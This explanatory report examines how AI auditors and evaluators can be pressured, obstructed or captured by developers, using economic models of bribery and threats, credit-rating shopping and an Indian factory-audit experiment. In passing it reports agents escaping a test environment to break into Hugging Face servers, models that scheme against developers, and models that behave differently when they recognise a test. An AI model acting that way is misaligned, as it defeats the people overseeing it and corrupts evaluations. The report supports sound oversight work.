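# Protecting AI auditors and verification bodies from coercion by the parties they check

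## Who checks AI developers, and how the checkers can be pressured

A verification body is a private, governmental or international organisation that checks another party's claims or compliance and reports what it finds. In artificial intelligence, these claims come mostly from the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and to strengthen their safeguards as the models improve. Customers, insurers and legislators have little means of checking whether they do, so they have begun to rely on outsiders who have access to the companies. But the companies, and the governments that run their own testing centres, can often punish a checker for an unwelcome report, keep it away from the evidence, or make it so dependent on them that it is reluctant to write such a report.

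An evaluator is an outside organisation or person that tests AI models or examines a developer's safety practices. An auditor judges compliance against a stated standard and issues a formal opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full audit system for frontier developers, and its definition of an audit also requires deep, secure access to non-public information. By that definition, there have so far been many evaluations of AI but few audits.

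### The kinds of checker

The best-known evaluators are specialist research organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can do. It also studies whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they never intended. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about scheming. OpenAI arranged outside tests of its GPT-5 model, covering long unaided work, deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory biology.

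These organisations come in by invitation, on terms they negotiate with the developer. This is true even of embedded assessment, which is meant to place outsiders inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. The four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are there by invitation, and safety researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say they have much less access than employees.

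Commercial firms test AI systems for clients, who give them access and pay them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, does this work. Illinois is about to enlarge this market. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that a state law of July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission third-party compliance audits from January 2028. The word "commission" suggests that developers will choose and pay their auditors.

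Government testing centres include the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department. The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. A speaker in a Lawfare discussion described such institutes as government-backed scientific offices and counted ten, of which only the EU AI Office was a regulator. The British and American centres test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. They too depend on developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes their agreements with companies as voluntary and OpenAI as among the first to sign.

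An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government approves to check AI systems against set criteria. A law can still let developers choose which approved body checks them. Organisations that hope to become IVOs have an interest in how legislators write the rules. When California considered an early scheme of this kind, Senate Bill 813, the state's Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become an approved body itself.

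### Why AI checkers are exposed

Most of the information a checker needs is on the developer's own computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model, until recently the usual form of outside evaluation, could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Such a test also cannot reveal whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of the model. An evaluator can check that only with access to records and staff that the developer controls. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers grant access to non-public information mostly through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that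 developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work.

Few people are qualified to check AI developers. According to a 2026 Fortune commentary in favour of independent verification, most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies that build the models. Curi gives examples of close ties between these companies and the rest of the field. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. In another case, an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former insiders are well suited to judge what a model can do. They have a point, since a rule that excluded everyone with a connection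 would leave few people to do the work. But every connection also gives critics an easy way to attack a report they dislike.

Companies grant most access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Companies also depend somewhat on evaluators. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit helps a developer win cautious customers. A company that ended an assessment programme it had announced would presumably also damage its reputation, though nobody has measured by how much.

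### Intimidation, obstruction and capture

Intimidation means threatening or punishing the checker or its sources, through lawsuits, dismissal, prosecution, violence or public attack. In a recent and disputed case, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI disputed this in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), saying that it dismissed the three for violating its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns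 or speaking out". It has not published details of the alleged violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Whichever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. The three wrote that employees were now afraid to speak. They have a stake in the dispute, but the worry is plausible, because an employee who receives a question from an evaluator will remember that Korbak lost his job after serving as METR's contact.

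Obstruction means keeping the checker from the evidence by refusing, delaying, narrowing or staging access. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and soon reached its query limit. Developers can restrict access in these ways without ill will, because they are racing one another to market and computing power is expensive, but the evaluator still ends up with limited evidence.

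Capture means making the checker dependent on, or sympathetic to, the party it checks, so that nobody has to threaten it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this kind of pressure on METR itself, an AI evaluator. In the pilot it covers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information with METR, and each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of that information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships shaped this offer and raised the bar for contesting a company's redactions. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier contracts. This is capture only in a weak sense, since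 a thoroughly captured body would be unlikely to disclose these concessions. METR reported no threat from any company.

Much of the friction between AI developers and their checkers is honest disagreement rather than coercion. A developer may contest a finding because it is wrong. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, and METR sent its four participants a courtesy draft a week before publication, then made minor edits for accuracy. Such exchanges are honest as long as the developer argues from evidence and the checker makes the final decision.

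Secrecy can be legitimate too. Developers hold trade secrets, customers' data, and security details that would help an attacker, and a careful evaluator protects these. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for work on unreleased models. Cases are harder to judge when the same restriction can also shield the developer from scrutiny. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay protects the public if the problem is a flaw that hackers could exploit, but it would mainly protect the company if assessors found that it had broken a safety promise.

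A workable test for a limit on a checker's access is whether the developer can name the secret it protects, and whether the checker can still settle the question another way, such as by reading a document on site without taking a copy. It also matters whether the checker may tell readers about the limit. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo secured this right from OpenAI. People will still disagree about particular limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

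### The pressure points

The party under check, or a government with a stake in the result, can apply pressure at eight points.

- Appointment: a party that chooses its own checker, or can reject named inspectors, can keep out those it fears.
- Pay: a checker that lives on fees from the party it checks risks its income when it reports bad news.
- Access: whoever holds the evidence can refuse it, delay it, narrow it or stage it.
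- Informants inside the developer: employees who speak to a checker may lose their jobs or face prosecution, and the checker then loses what only they could tell it.
- Publication: a power to redact, delay or veto a report lets the checked party decide what the public learns.
- Legal exposure: the threat of a lawsuit or a criminal charge can make an accurate finding too costly to publish.
- Later careers: a checker who hopes to work for the checked party next year has a reason to be gentle this year.
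- Tenure of the body's head: whoever can dismiss the head, or decline to renew the appointment, has a hold over the whole organisation.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields, and treats several of these points as deliberate design choices. A legislature can decide who selects and pays auditors, when they must rotate, what rights of access and protection from retaliation they have, and who sees the results. These choices interact. For instance, a checker that refuses the developer's money may still need the developer's permission to see anything.

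### What "independent" can mean

Calling a checker "independent" is not very useful without specifying in what respect. A checker is independent in ownership if the party it checks does not own or control it, and in funding if its income does not come from that party. It is independent in judgement if it chooses its own methods and draws its own conclusions, and in publication if it can report those conclusions without permission.

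A body can be independent in one way and not in another. METR is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant quantity of free tokens (the units in which AI companies meter use of their models) from the companies, and it needs their consent to see unreleased systems. A consultancy owned only by its founders may still depend on a client for publication. Raji and colleagues cite the consulting company ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software, where HireVue's part in publication led to conflicting accounts of what the audit had found. A government testing centre is neither owned nor funded by the developer, but ministers can cut its budget, change its mission or replace its director.

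Evaluators can also depend on others for the means to run their tests, which people tend to overlook. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence as requiring freedom of judgement and reporting, the practical means to run and repeat tests, and the institutional continuity to keep doing so. The researchers examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint exercises by ten national and regional institutes. Where evaluators designed the tests but others controlled the computers, models or funds, the evaluators were at most partly independent. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for example, Kenya's institute built test tasks on fraud and phishing, but no record shows that it ran a model. The finding follows partly from the definition, which counts the ability to continue without a provider's approval as part of independence,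 and the researchers coded the cases from documents. Still, an inquiry into only ownership and funding would have missed this dependence.

### What the evidence can show

Evidence on protecting checkers comes from several disciplines. Economists can use models to explain why a bribe or a threat would work and what would weaken it, given assumptions about what each party wants and knows, but these models don't measure how large the effect is in practice. Researchers can measure effects through experiments. If they assign payment rules to auditors at random, they can attribute a systematic difference in honesty to the rule. But they cannot randomise threats against a weapons inspector, and a rule that works in factories may fail where a government's survival is at stake.

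Statistical studies, such as those of credit ratings, cover far more decisions than any experiment, and those decisions were made under real commercial pressure. But borrowers choose their raters, so a weak borrower may end up with a lenient rater even if nobody pressured the rater. Case histories record threats, dismissals and refusals that no data set contains, but they favour events that make headlines, such as a director's dismissal, because an inspector who quietly softens a paragraph leaves no trace. The AI cases of 2025 and 2026 are also recent, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the people involved in the disputes.

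Older fields are informative partly because the truth often came out later. Investors found out which bonds defaulted, and investigators found out what weapons Iraq had, so we can compare the checkers' reports with the facts. In these fields, as in AI, a party with secrets and something to lose controls much of what the checker can see. But AI changes faster, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. AI also has few developers. METR's pilot covered four, and an evaluator that fell out with one of them would lose a quarter of its material. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently, as Chan told Axios, which a factory chimney cannot do. Lessons about how pay, fear and career hopes alter what people report should therefore apply to AI better than lessons about how often to inspect, or how much a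 single clean result proves.

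## What economic theory says about bribes, threats and refused access

Economists who study corrupt checkers usually start from a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. A principal who lacks the time or skill to learn something about an agent hires a supervisor to find it out. In Tirole's version, the principal owns a firm, the agent is a worker, and the supervisor is a foreman who sometimes learns how productive the worker could be. In AI, the principal is whoever relies on the evaluator's report, such as a regulator or an insurer, the agent is the developer, and the supervisor is the evaluator.

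### Paying for silence

In Tirole's model, the supervisor finds either hard evidence or nothing. She can hide evidence but cannot forge it. An agent with something to hide gains if she claims to have found nothing, and can share that gain with her. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million if an evaluator reported a serious flaw just before a launch. The developer would pay up to $10 million for the evaluator's silence.

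The principal can prevent bribery by rewarding the supervisor for reporting evidence. The difference between this reward and what she earns for reporting nothing must exceed what the agent would pay her to suppress the evidence. This is called the collusion-proof condition. Tirole showed that the principal gains nothing by tolerating bribes, because a contract that meets this condition can achieve any result that a contract permitting bribes could.

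Meeting the condition can be very expensive. A delayed launch may cost a frontier developer far more than $10 million, and a regulator is unlikely to pay evaluators bonuses on that scale. Large rewards for bad news would also tempt evaluators to exaggerate, a danger Tirole set aside by assuming that nobody can forge evidence. It may be cheaper to reduce what an evaluator can gain by staying silent, which a back-check (a second, independent inspection of the same subject) does. If the back-check has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw, the developer in the example would pay at most $5 million for the first evaluator's silence.

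Many AI evaluation arrangements fall well short of the condition because the people who rely on the report pay the evaluator nothing. Under issuer-pays, the agent (the developer) chooses and pays its supervisor (the evaluator). The developer can then reward a lenient report by renewing the contract, which is legal and leaves no trace of a deal.

Collusion can also begin before the inspection. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. It finds that the principal can sometimes ignore this possibility, in particular where supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. That is a doubtful assumption for frontier AI, where a thorough evaluation takes scarce staff and a lot of computing power. An evaluator that accepted a narrow scope in the hope of future work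 could truthfully report everything it found, so a back-check would catch the problem only if the second inspector looked beyond that scope.

### Adding threats

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a pressure group that can use threats as well as bribes. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead?", refers to the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials. Threats in the model also include lawsuits and press smears, which an AI evaluator might plausibly face.

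The group wants a favour from an official. It offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p* if he refuses. Granting the favour costs him *c*, which reflects his conscience and the risk of exposure. He gives in if *b* + *p* is at least *c*, so a threat can replace part of a bribe. An official whose *c* is $100,000 would want a bribe of $100,000 if nobody threatened him. If he is threatened with a punishment that he considers as bad as losing $60,000, a bribe of $40,000 is enough.

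A threat costs the group little if the official complies, because the group has to carry it out only when he refuses. Some officials always refuse, because they are incorruptible or are being watched. Suppose one in ten does, and that inflicting $60,000 of harm costs the group $60,000. Bribes alone would cost the group an average of $90,000 per official. Combining a smaller bribe with the threat would cost $42,000, with $36,000 spent on bribes and $6,000 on punishment. Dal Bó and colleagues give an example from June 2002, when the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

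Threats make influence cheaper, so groups with less to gain also attempt it, and corruption becomes more frequent. If AI evaluators gave way at the first hint of a lawsuit, no developer would need to file one. A shortage of lawsuits against evaluators could therefore mean that developers make no threats, or that their threats work. However, Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the official believes the threat. A developer that sued a respected evaluator would draw attention to the finding it disliked, so some threats in AI may be bluffs.

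Choosing honest people doesn't solve the problem. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) presents an earlier model in which every politician is honest and groups can only make threats, yet the groups still get their way. One of its conclusions is that voters may reasonably prefer "strong" leaders. For a verification body, strength would presumably mean money in reserve, good lawyers and allies who would protest on its behalf.

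### Who will take the job, and whether immunity helps

Threats also affect who is willing to serve. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that people apply for a public post if they expect it to be worth at least as much as private work, and that the recruiter picks the most able applicant. Once a pressure group is active, the official loses the full size of the threat whether he accepts or refuses. In the example above, he suffers $60,000 of harm if he refuses. If he accepts, he receives $40,000 for something that costs him $100,000, so he again loses $60,000. People with good alternatives therefore stay away. This should worry anyone recruiting AI evaluators, since the companies being checked also want to hire them. Higher pay would help, but Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that where threats are severe, it may cost less to limit the pressure than to pay people enough to endure it.

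Legal immunity is one way to limit coercion. In 2002 Mario Blejer, the president of Argentina's central bank, asked for immunity for the bank's leaders, partly because he had trouble attracting distinguished professionals to its board. He resigned after Congress rejected the proposal.

Legal immunity protects honest officials from malicious cases and corrupt officials from deserved ones, so whether it reduces corruption depends on the quality of the courts. Immunity reduces corruption where courts are weak, because those courts catch few bribe-takers and let many false accusations through. Good courts already throw out most false accusations, so immunity there mainly protects corrupt officials and increases corruption. It can still attract more able people to the post, so a country with good courts has to weigh abler officials against more corruption.

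Two features of the model limit how well it applies to evaluators. First, it has a single degree of immunity for both malicious and deserved cases. Lawmakers could instead shield evaluators from lawsuits over findings published in good faith, but leave them liable for taking bribes or knowingly writing false reports. Second, the model treats an accusation as harmless if the court rejects it. In practice, the cost of defending a case can ruin an evaluator that wins it, so some protection from lawsuits may be worthwhile even where courts are good.

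### What honesty costs the checker

The same comparison applies to an evaluator deciding what to write. Suppose that an honest, unfavourable report would lose it $4 million of business from the developer and bring a lawsuit that costs $1 million to defend. A false, favourable report avoids both costs but exposes the evaluator to a penalty if somebody detects it. Leaving conscience aside, the false report is worthwhile unless:

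detection probability × penalty > lost business + cost of the threatened lawsuit

With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $50 million for the expected penalty to exceed $5 million. The table shows how this figure changes if developers pay into a common pool that assigns and pays the evaluators, so that evaluators lose no business over an unfavourable report, and if back-checks raise the chance of detection to 50%.

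| Arrangement | Cost of honesty | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays, few back-checks | $5m | 10% | $50m |
| Pooled funding, few back-checks | $1m | 10% | $10m |
| Developer pays, frequent back-checks | $5m | 50% | $10m |
| Pooled funding, frequent back-checks | $1m | 50% | $2m |
| Pooled funding, frequent back-checks, legal costs covered | $0 | 50% | $0 |

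In the bottom row honesty costs the evaluator nothing, so any expected penalty is enough, however small.

These invented figures suggest why heavy fines alone are a poor safeguard. An evaluator with $10 million in assets cannot pay a $50 million fine. If $10 million is the most it can lose and the chance of detection is 10%, its expected loss is $1 million, a fifth of what honesty would cost it. Very large penalties would also frighten off careful people who fear punishment for an honest mistake. It seems better to raise the chance of detection and keep honesty from being expensive, a combination researchers tried with factory auditors in Gujarat, India.

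Pooled funding removes less of the pressure on evaluators that, like METR, depend on developers for access rather than fees. A fund can replace fees and pay lawyers, but only the developer can give access to its systems, whether by choice or because a law compels it. The right-hand side of the inequality should also include the loss of that access.

### Reading a refusal

Two articles from 1981 imply that a developer should gain little by refusing to let an evaluator in. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made a similar argument about sellers who can prove how good their products are.

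Imagine ten developers whose safety practices deserve scores from 1 to 10, one developer at each score. Each can prove its score by admitting an evaluator. If they all stay silent, customers assume each has the average score, 5.5. The developer at 10 gains by proving its score, so it does. The remaining developers now average 5, which gives the developer at 9 a reason to come forward, and then the developer at 8. This continues without anyone being compelled, until only the worst developer is silent and customers can infer that its score is 1.

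The argument depends on several conditions. The developer must be able to provide proof without any loss to itself. Customers must know that it could have done so, draw the right conclusion from its silence, and be able to act on that conclusion. Each of these conditions can fail in AI. A developer with excellent safety practices may refuse access because it fears for its trade secrets. The public may never learn that anyone asked. Customers who do learn of a refusal may keep using the model because it is the best available.

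Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, examined what happens when contacts between a borrower and its raters are hidden. If investors know that a rating exists, the borrower has to disclose it, as Milgrom would predict. If investors do not know, the borrower can disclose only the good ratings, even when investors are fully rational. Investors adjust the prices they pay for this bias, but the ratings become a less reliable guide to which projects are worth funding, so money goes to the wrong ones.

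A published refusal is informative even if some sound developers refuse too. Suppose 20 of every 100 developers have a serious flaw, and flawed developers refuse access 60% of the time while sound ones refuse 10% of the time. Then 12 flawed developers and 8 sound ones refuse, so 60% of those that refuse have a flaw, three times the rate among all developers. Of the 80 that agree, 8 have a flaw, so agreeing lowers the probability of a flaw from 20% to 10% before the evaluator has tested anything.

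The strength of this inference depends mostly on how often sound developers refuse. If 30% of them refused, the probability of a flaw after a refusal would be only one in three, but if 2% did, it would be 88%. This is an argument for managed access, or inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let the inspector settle the question. Protecting secrets removes the best innocent reason for refusing, so any remaining refusals are more suspicious.

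Publishing refusals also matters. Suppose that evaluators approach only half of all developers and nobody announces refusals. The public then cannot tell whether a developer without a report refused or was never asked. At the original refusal rates, such a developer has about a 27% chance of having a flaw, barely above the 20% that customers would have assumed anyway. Even a published refusal is weak evidence about any one company, since 8 of the 20 refusers in the example are sound. It would justify further inquiry or a temporary restriction better than a finding of guilt.

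### Shopping for a favourable report

A developer that must show customers a report may still be able to choose which one. Economists have studied this choice mainly in credit ratings, where a company or bank that issues a bond pays an agency to judge how likely investors are to get their money back. In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp asked why ratings had become inflated only recently, when issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They argued that the assets being rated had become more complex.

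In their account, every agency gives an honest, unbiased forecast, but the issuer can pick among the forecasts. When an asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by picking the highest forecast. When it is complex, they disagree, and the highest forecast may be far too high even though no agency has lied. Suppose an asset deserves a score of 50 and each of two agencies is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 too low. The higher of the two scores averages 51. If the errors are 10 points instead, it averages 55, and with four agencies the highest score averages almost 59. AI evaluation probably resembles the complex case, because methods are new and competent evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model.

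In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) also allowed the agencies to lie. In their model, an agency announces its fee, receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Issuers don't pay for bad ratings, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. Its reputation gives it a reason to be honest, because if it ignores a bad signal and the investment later defaults, investors find out and stop listening to it. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss from damaging its reputation.

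Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time, and exposure would cost the agency $4 million in future profits. Inflating a rating then costs the agency an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × $4 million, or $720,000, so any larger fee makes inflation worthwhile. If a boom cuts the default rate to 5%, the expected cost falls to $180,000. In the model, ratings are therefore worst in good times, which fits some evidence from the American housing boom. An AI evaluator might face a similarly small deterrent, because a flaw it ignored could go unnoticed for years.

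Rating inflation also depends on the investors. In the model, some are sophisticated and discount a suspicious rating, while others trust it completely. When more investors are trusting, an inflated rating is worth more to the issuer, so the agency can charge a higher fee for it.

Bolton and colleagues found that under a broad range of assumptions two competing agencies serve the market less well than one. When they extended the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depended on the profits it could still earn, a single agency always did better. The main reason is that a second agency gives the issuer another chance to obtain a good rating. Suppose two honest agencies each have a 10% chance of mistaking a bad investment for a good one, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 19%. Two ratings contain more information than one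 if investors see both, but the issuer publishes the mistaken rating and withholds the other, and the trusting investors buy.

A monopoly rating agency is not necessarily more honest. It can charge more for a good rating, which increases its temptation to inflate, though it probably has more future business to lose. The result also depends on investors who trust ratings and issuers who are free to suppress reports. Even so, the result is a warning for any scheme in which AI developers choose among approved verification organisations. Approving more organisations may lower prices and improve methods, but it also gives a flawed developer more chances to find one that misses the flaw or will overlook it.

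Bolton and colleagues would have issuers pay a rating agency before it proposes a rating, so that the fee doesn't depend on the rating. This removes the agency's reason to inflate. They would also require disclosure of every rating an agency produces, because an issuer could otherwise buy several and publish only the best. An agency that is sure of its fee has less reason to work hard, so they suggest outside oversight of its methods. Even with these measures, an issuer that already knows which agency is lenient can hire only that one and disclose everything. Preventing this would probably require someone other than the issuer to assign the agency.

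### Bias, loyalty and states

The models of bribes, threats and inflated ratings assume that a checker chooses to write a misleading report after weighing the gains and losses. Much misjudgement is probably unintentional. An evaluator who likes the developer's staff and hopes to work with them again may read an ambiguous test result charitably without noticing. A penalty for lying has little effect on someone who believes the report is true. A second reader with no connection to the developer could help more, because they wouldn't have the same wish to excuse the result.

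Loyalty is difficult to fit into the models too. One could treat it as part of *c*, the cost to the official of doing the favour, but it can raise or lower *c*. An evaluator devoted to public safety may turn down an offer that would be rational to accept. One loyal to former colleagues at the developer may stay silent without any bribe, and an investigator looking for payments will then find none.

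The largest omission concerns governments. Someone must impose the penalties, and Dal Bó and colleagues' results on immunity assume courts that can judge the accusations a pressure group brings. A state that expels inspectors may answer to no court, and it can instruct its own prosecutors and cut a testing centre's budget. Publishing its refusal of access will hurt it only if other states respond. It can also threaten inspectors with prison, which a defence fund could not offset even if it paid for their lawyers.

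## Experiments on paying auditors and placing observers

If the theory of collusion is right, auditors should report more honestly when the firms they audit no longer choose or pay them and someone re-inspects part of their work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on factories in the industrial state of Gujarat in western India in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Other experiments have examined how having a client affects an auditor's judgement, and how officials and political parties behave when observers watch some places and not others.

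### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its licence. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

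The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a four-part reform for two years and left the other 240 under the old system.

- Assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Payment: a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
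- Back-checks: engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare both groups' reports with independent readings.

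Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas. The back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit, which let a plant pass without looking implausibly clean. The reform greatly reduced false reports but did not end them.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
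| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. Because the same firms were more lenient with plants that paid them, the difference was not simply due to better auditors joining the reformed system, and replacing the auditors would probably have achieved little.

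Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports made plants cleaner where they expected the regulator to act. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect is less certain, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

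### Which part of the reform worked

No plant received only one part of the reform, so the experiment supports the reform as a whole but doesn't measure how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues judged the sample too small to test the parts separately, but they have some weaker evidence on three of them.

The evidence is strongest for accuracy pay. Pollution readings in the reformed group fell with each season of the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while readings under the old system stayed flat. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that auditors who were still underreporting pollution did so less once it cost them money. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also mattered by themselves. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system, where they had thought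 no one was checking them, became more accurate at such plants. Higher pay probably did little on its own, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra money in either case and still reported differently under each.

There is no separate evidence on the effects of random assignment and central payment. This matters because proposals to pool audit fees sometimes cite Gujarat but adopt only the payment rule. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant can still bribe an auditor paid from a central fund unless a back-check might expose the false report. Without random assignment, lenient auditors would still have a commercial advantage even with back-checks, because plants would keep hiring them.

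The reform also did not address plants that avoided an audit. Around 30% filed no report in a given year, with no significant difference between the groups. Some had closed or were exempt, but others risked the penalty, and there are signs that these included especially dirty plants. Pooled fees would likewise not stop an AI developer from refusing access.

Two years may also be too short to test whether plants and auditors would eventually learn to bribe the back-checkers. However, the reform was cheap. The researchers estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive.

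### Bias without dishonesty

Auditors may knowingly invent a pollution reading, but they can also favour a client unintentionally. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the gradual form of this unintentional bias, in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

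Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for bias from conflicts of interest in three experiments. One used 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases that accounting rules did not settle. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, but the client was imaginary and no money was at stake. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form mentioned "independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

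That experiment could not show whether the auditors believed their own answers. To find out, the researchers recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, to value a company that was up for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenter a private estimate, and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of independent experts' valuation of $14 million. Favouring the client in this estimate could only lose them money. Even so, the sellers' advisers put the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, yet their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

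This private bias did not differ significantly between advisers whose main fee was flat, those who shared in their client's gains, and those who hoped for future business. In another experiment, with 112 people, all the advisers had a flat fee, but some never met their client while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The two sides again disagreed widely, and meeting the client made no significant difference. With only about nine advisers in each condition, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or of meeting the client.

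The professional body for American accountants is more optimistic. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, it acknowledges the pressure on auditors but holds that they can be independent enough for people to rely on their work. The laboratory evidence against this view has gaps. The advisers had first argued for their client, which auditors are not supposed to do, and some may have kept to their earlier figure to be consistent. No participants faced punishment for fraud. Still, people gave up a bonus to favour a client who could not see their answer, which is hard to explain unless they believed what they wrote.

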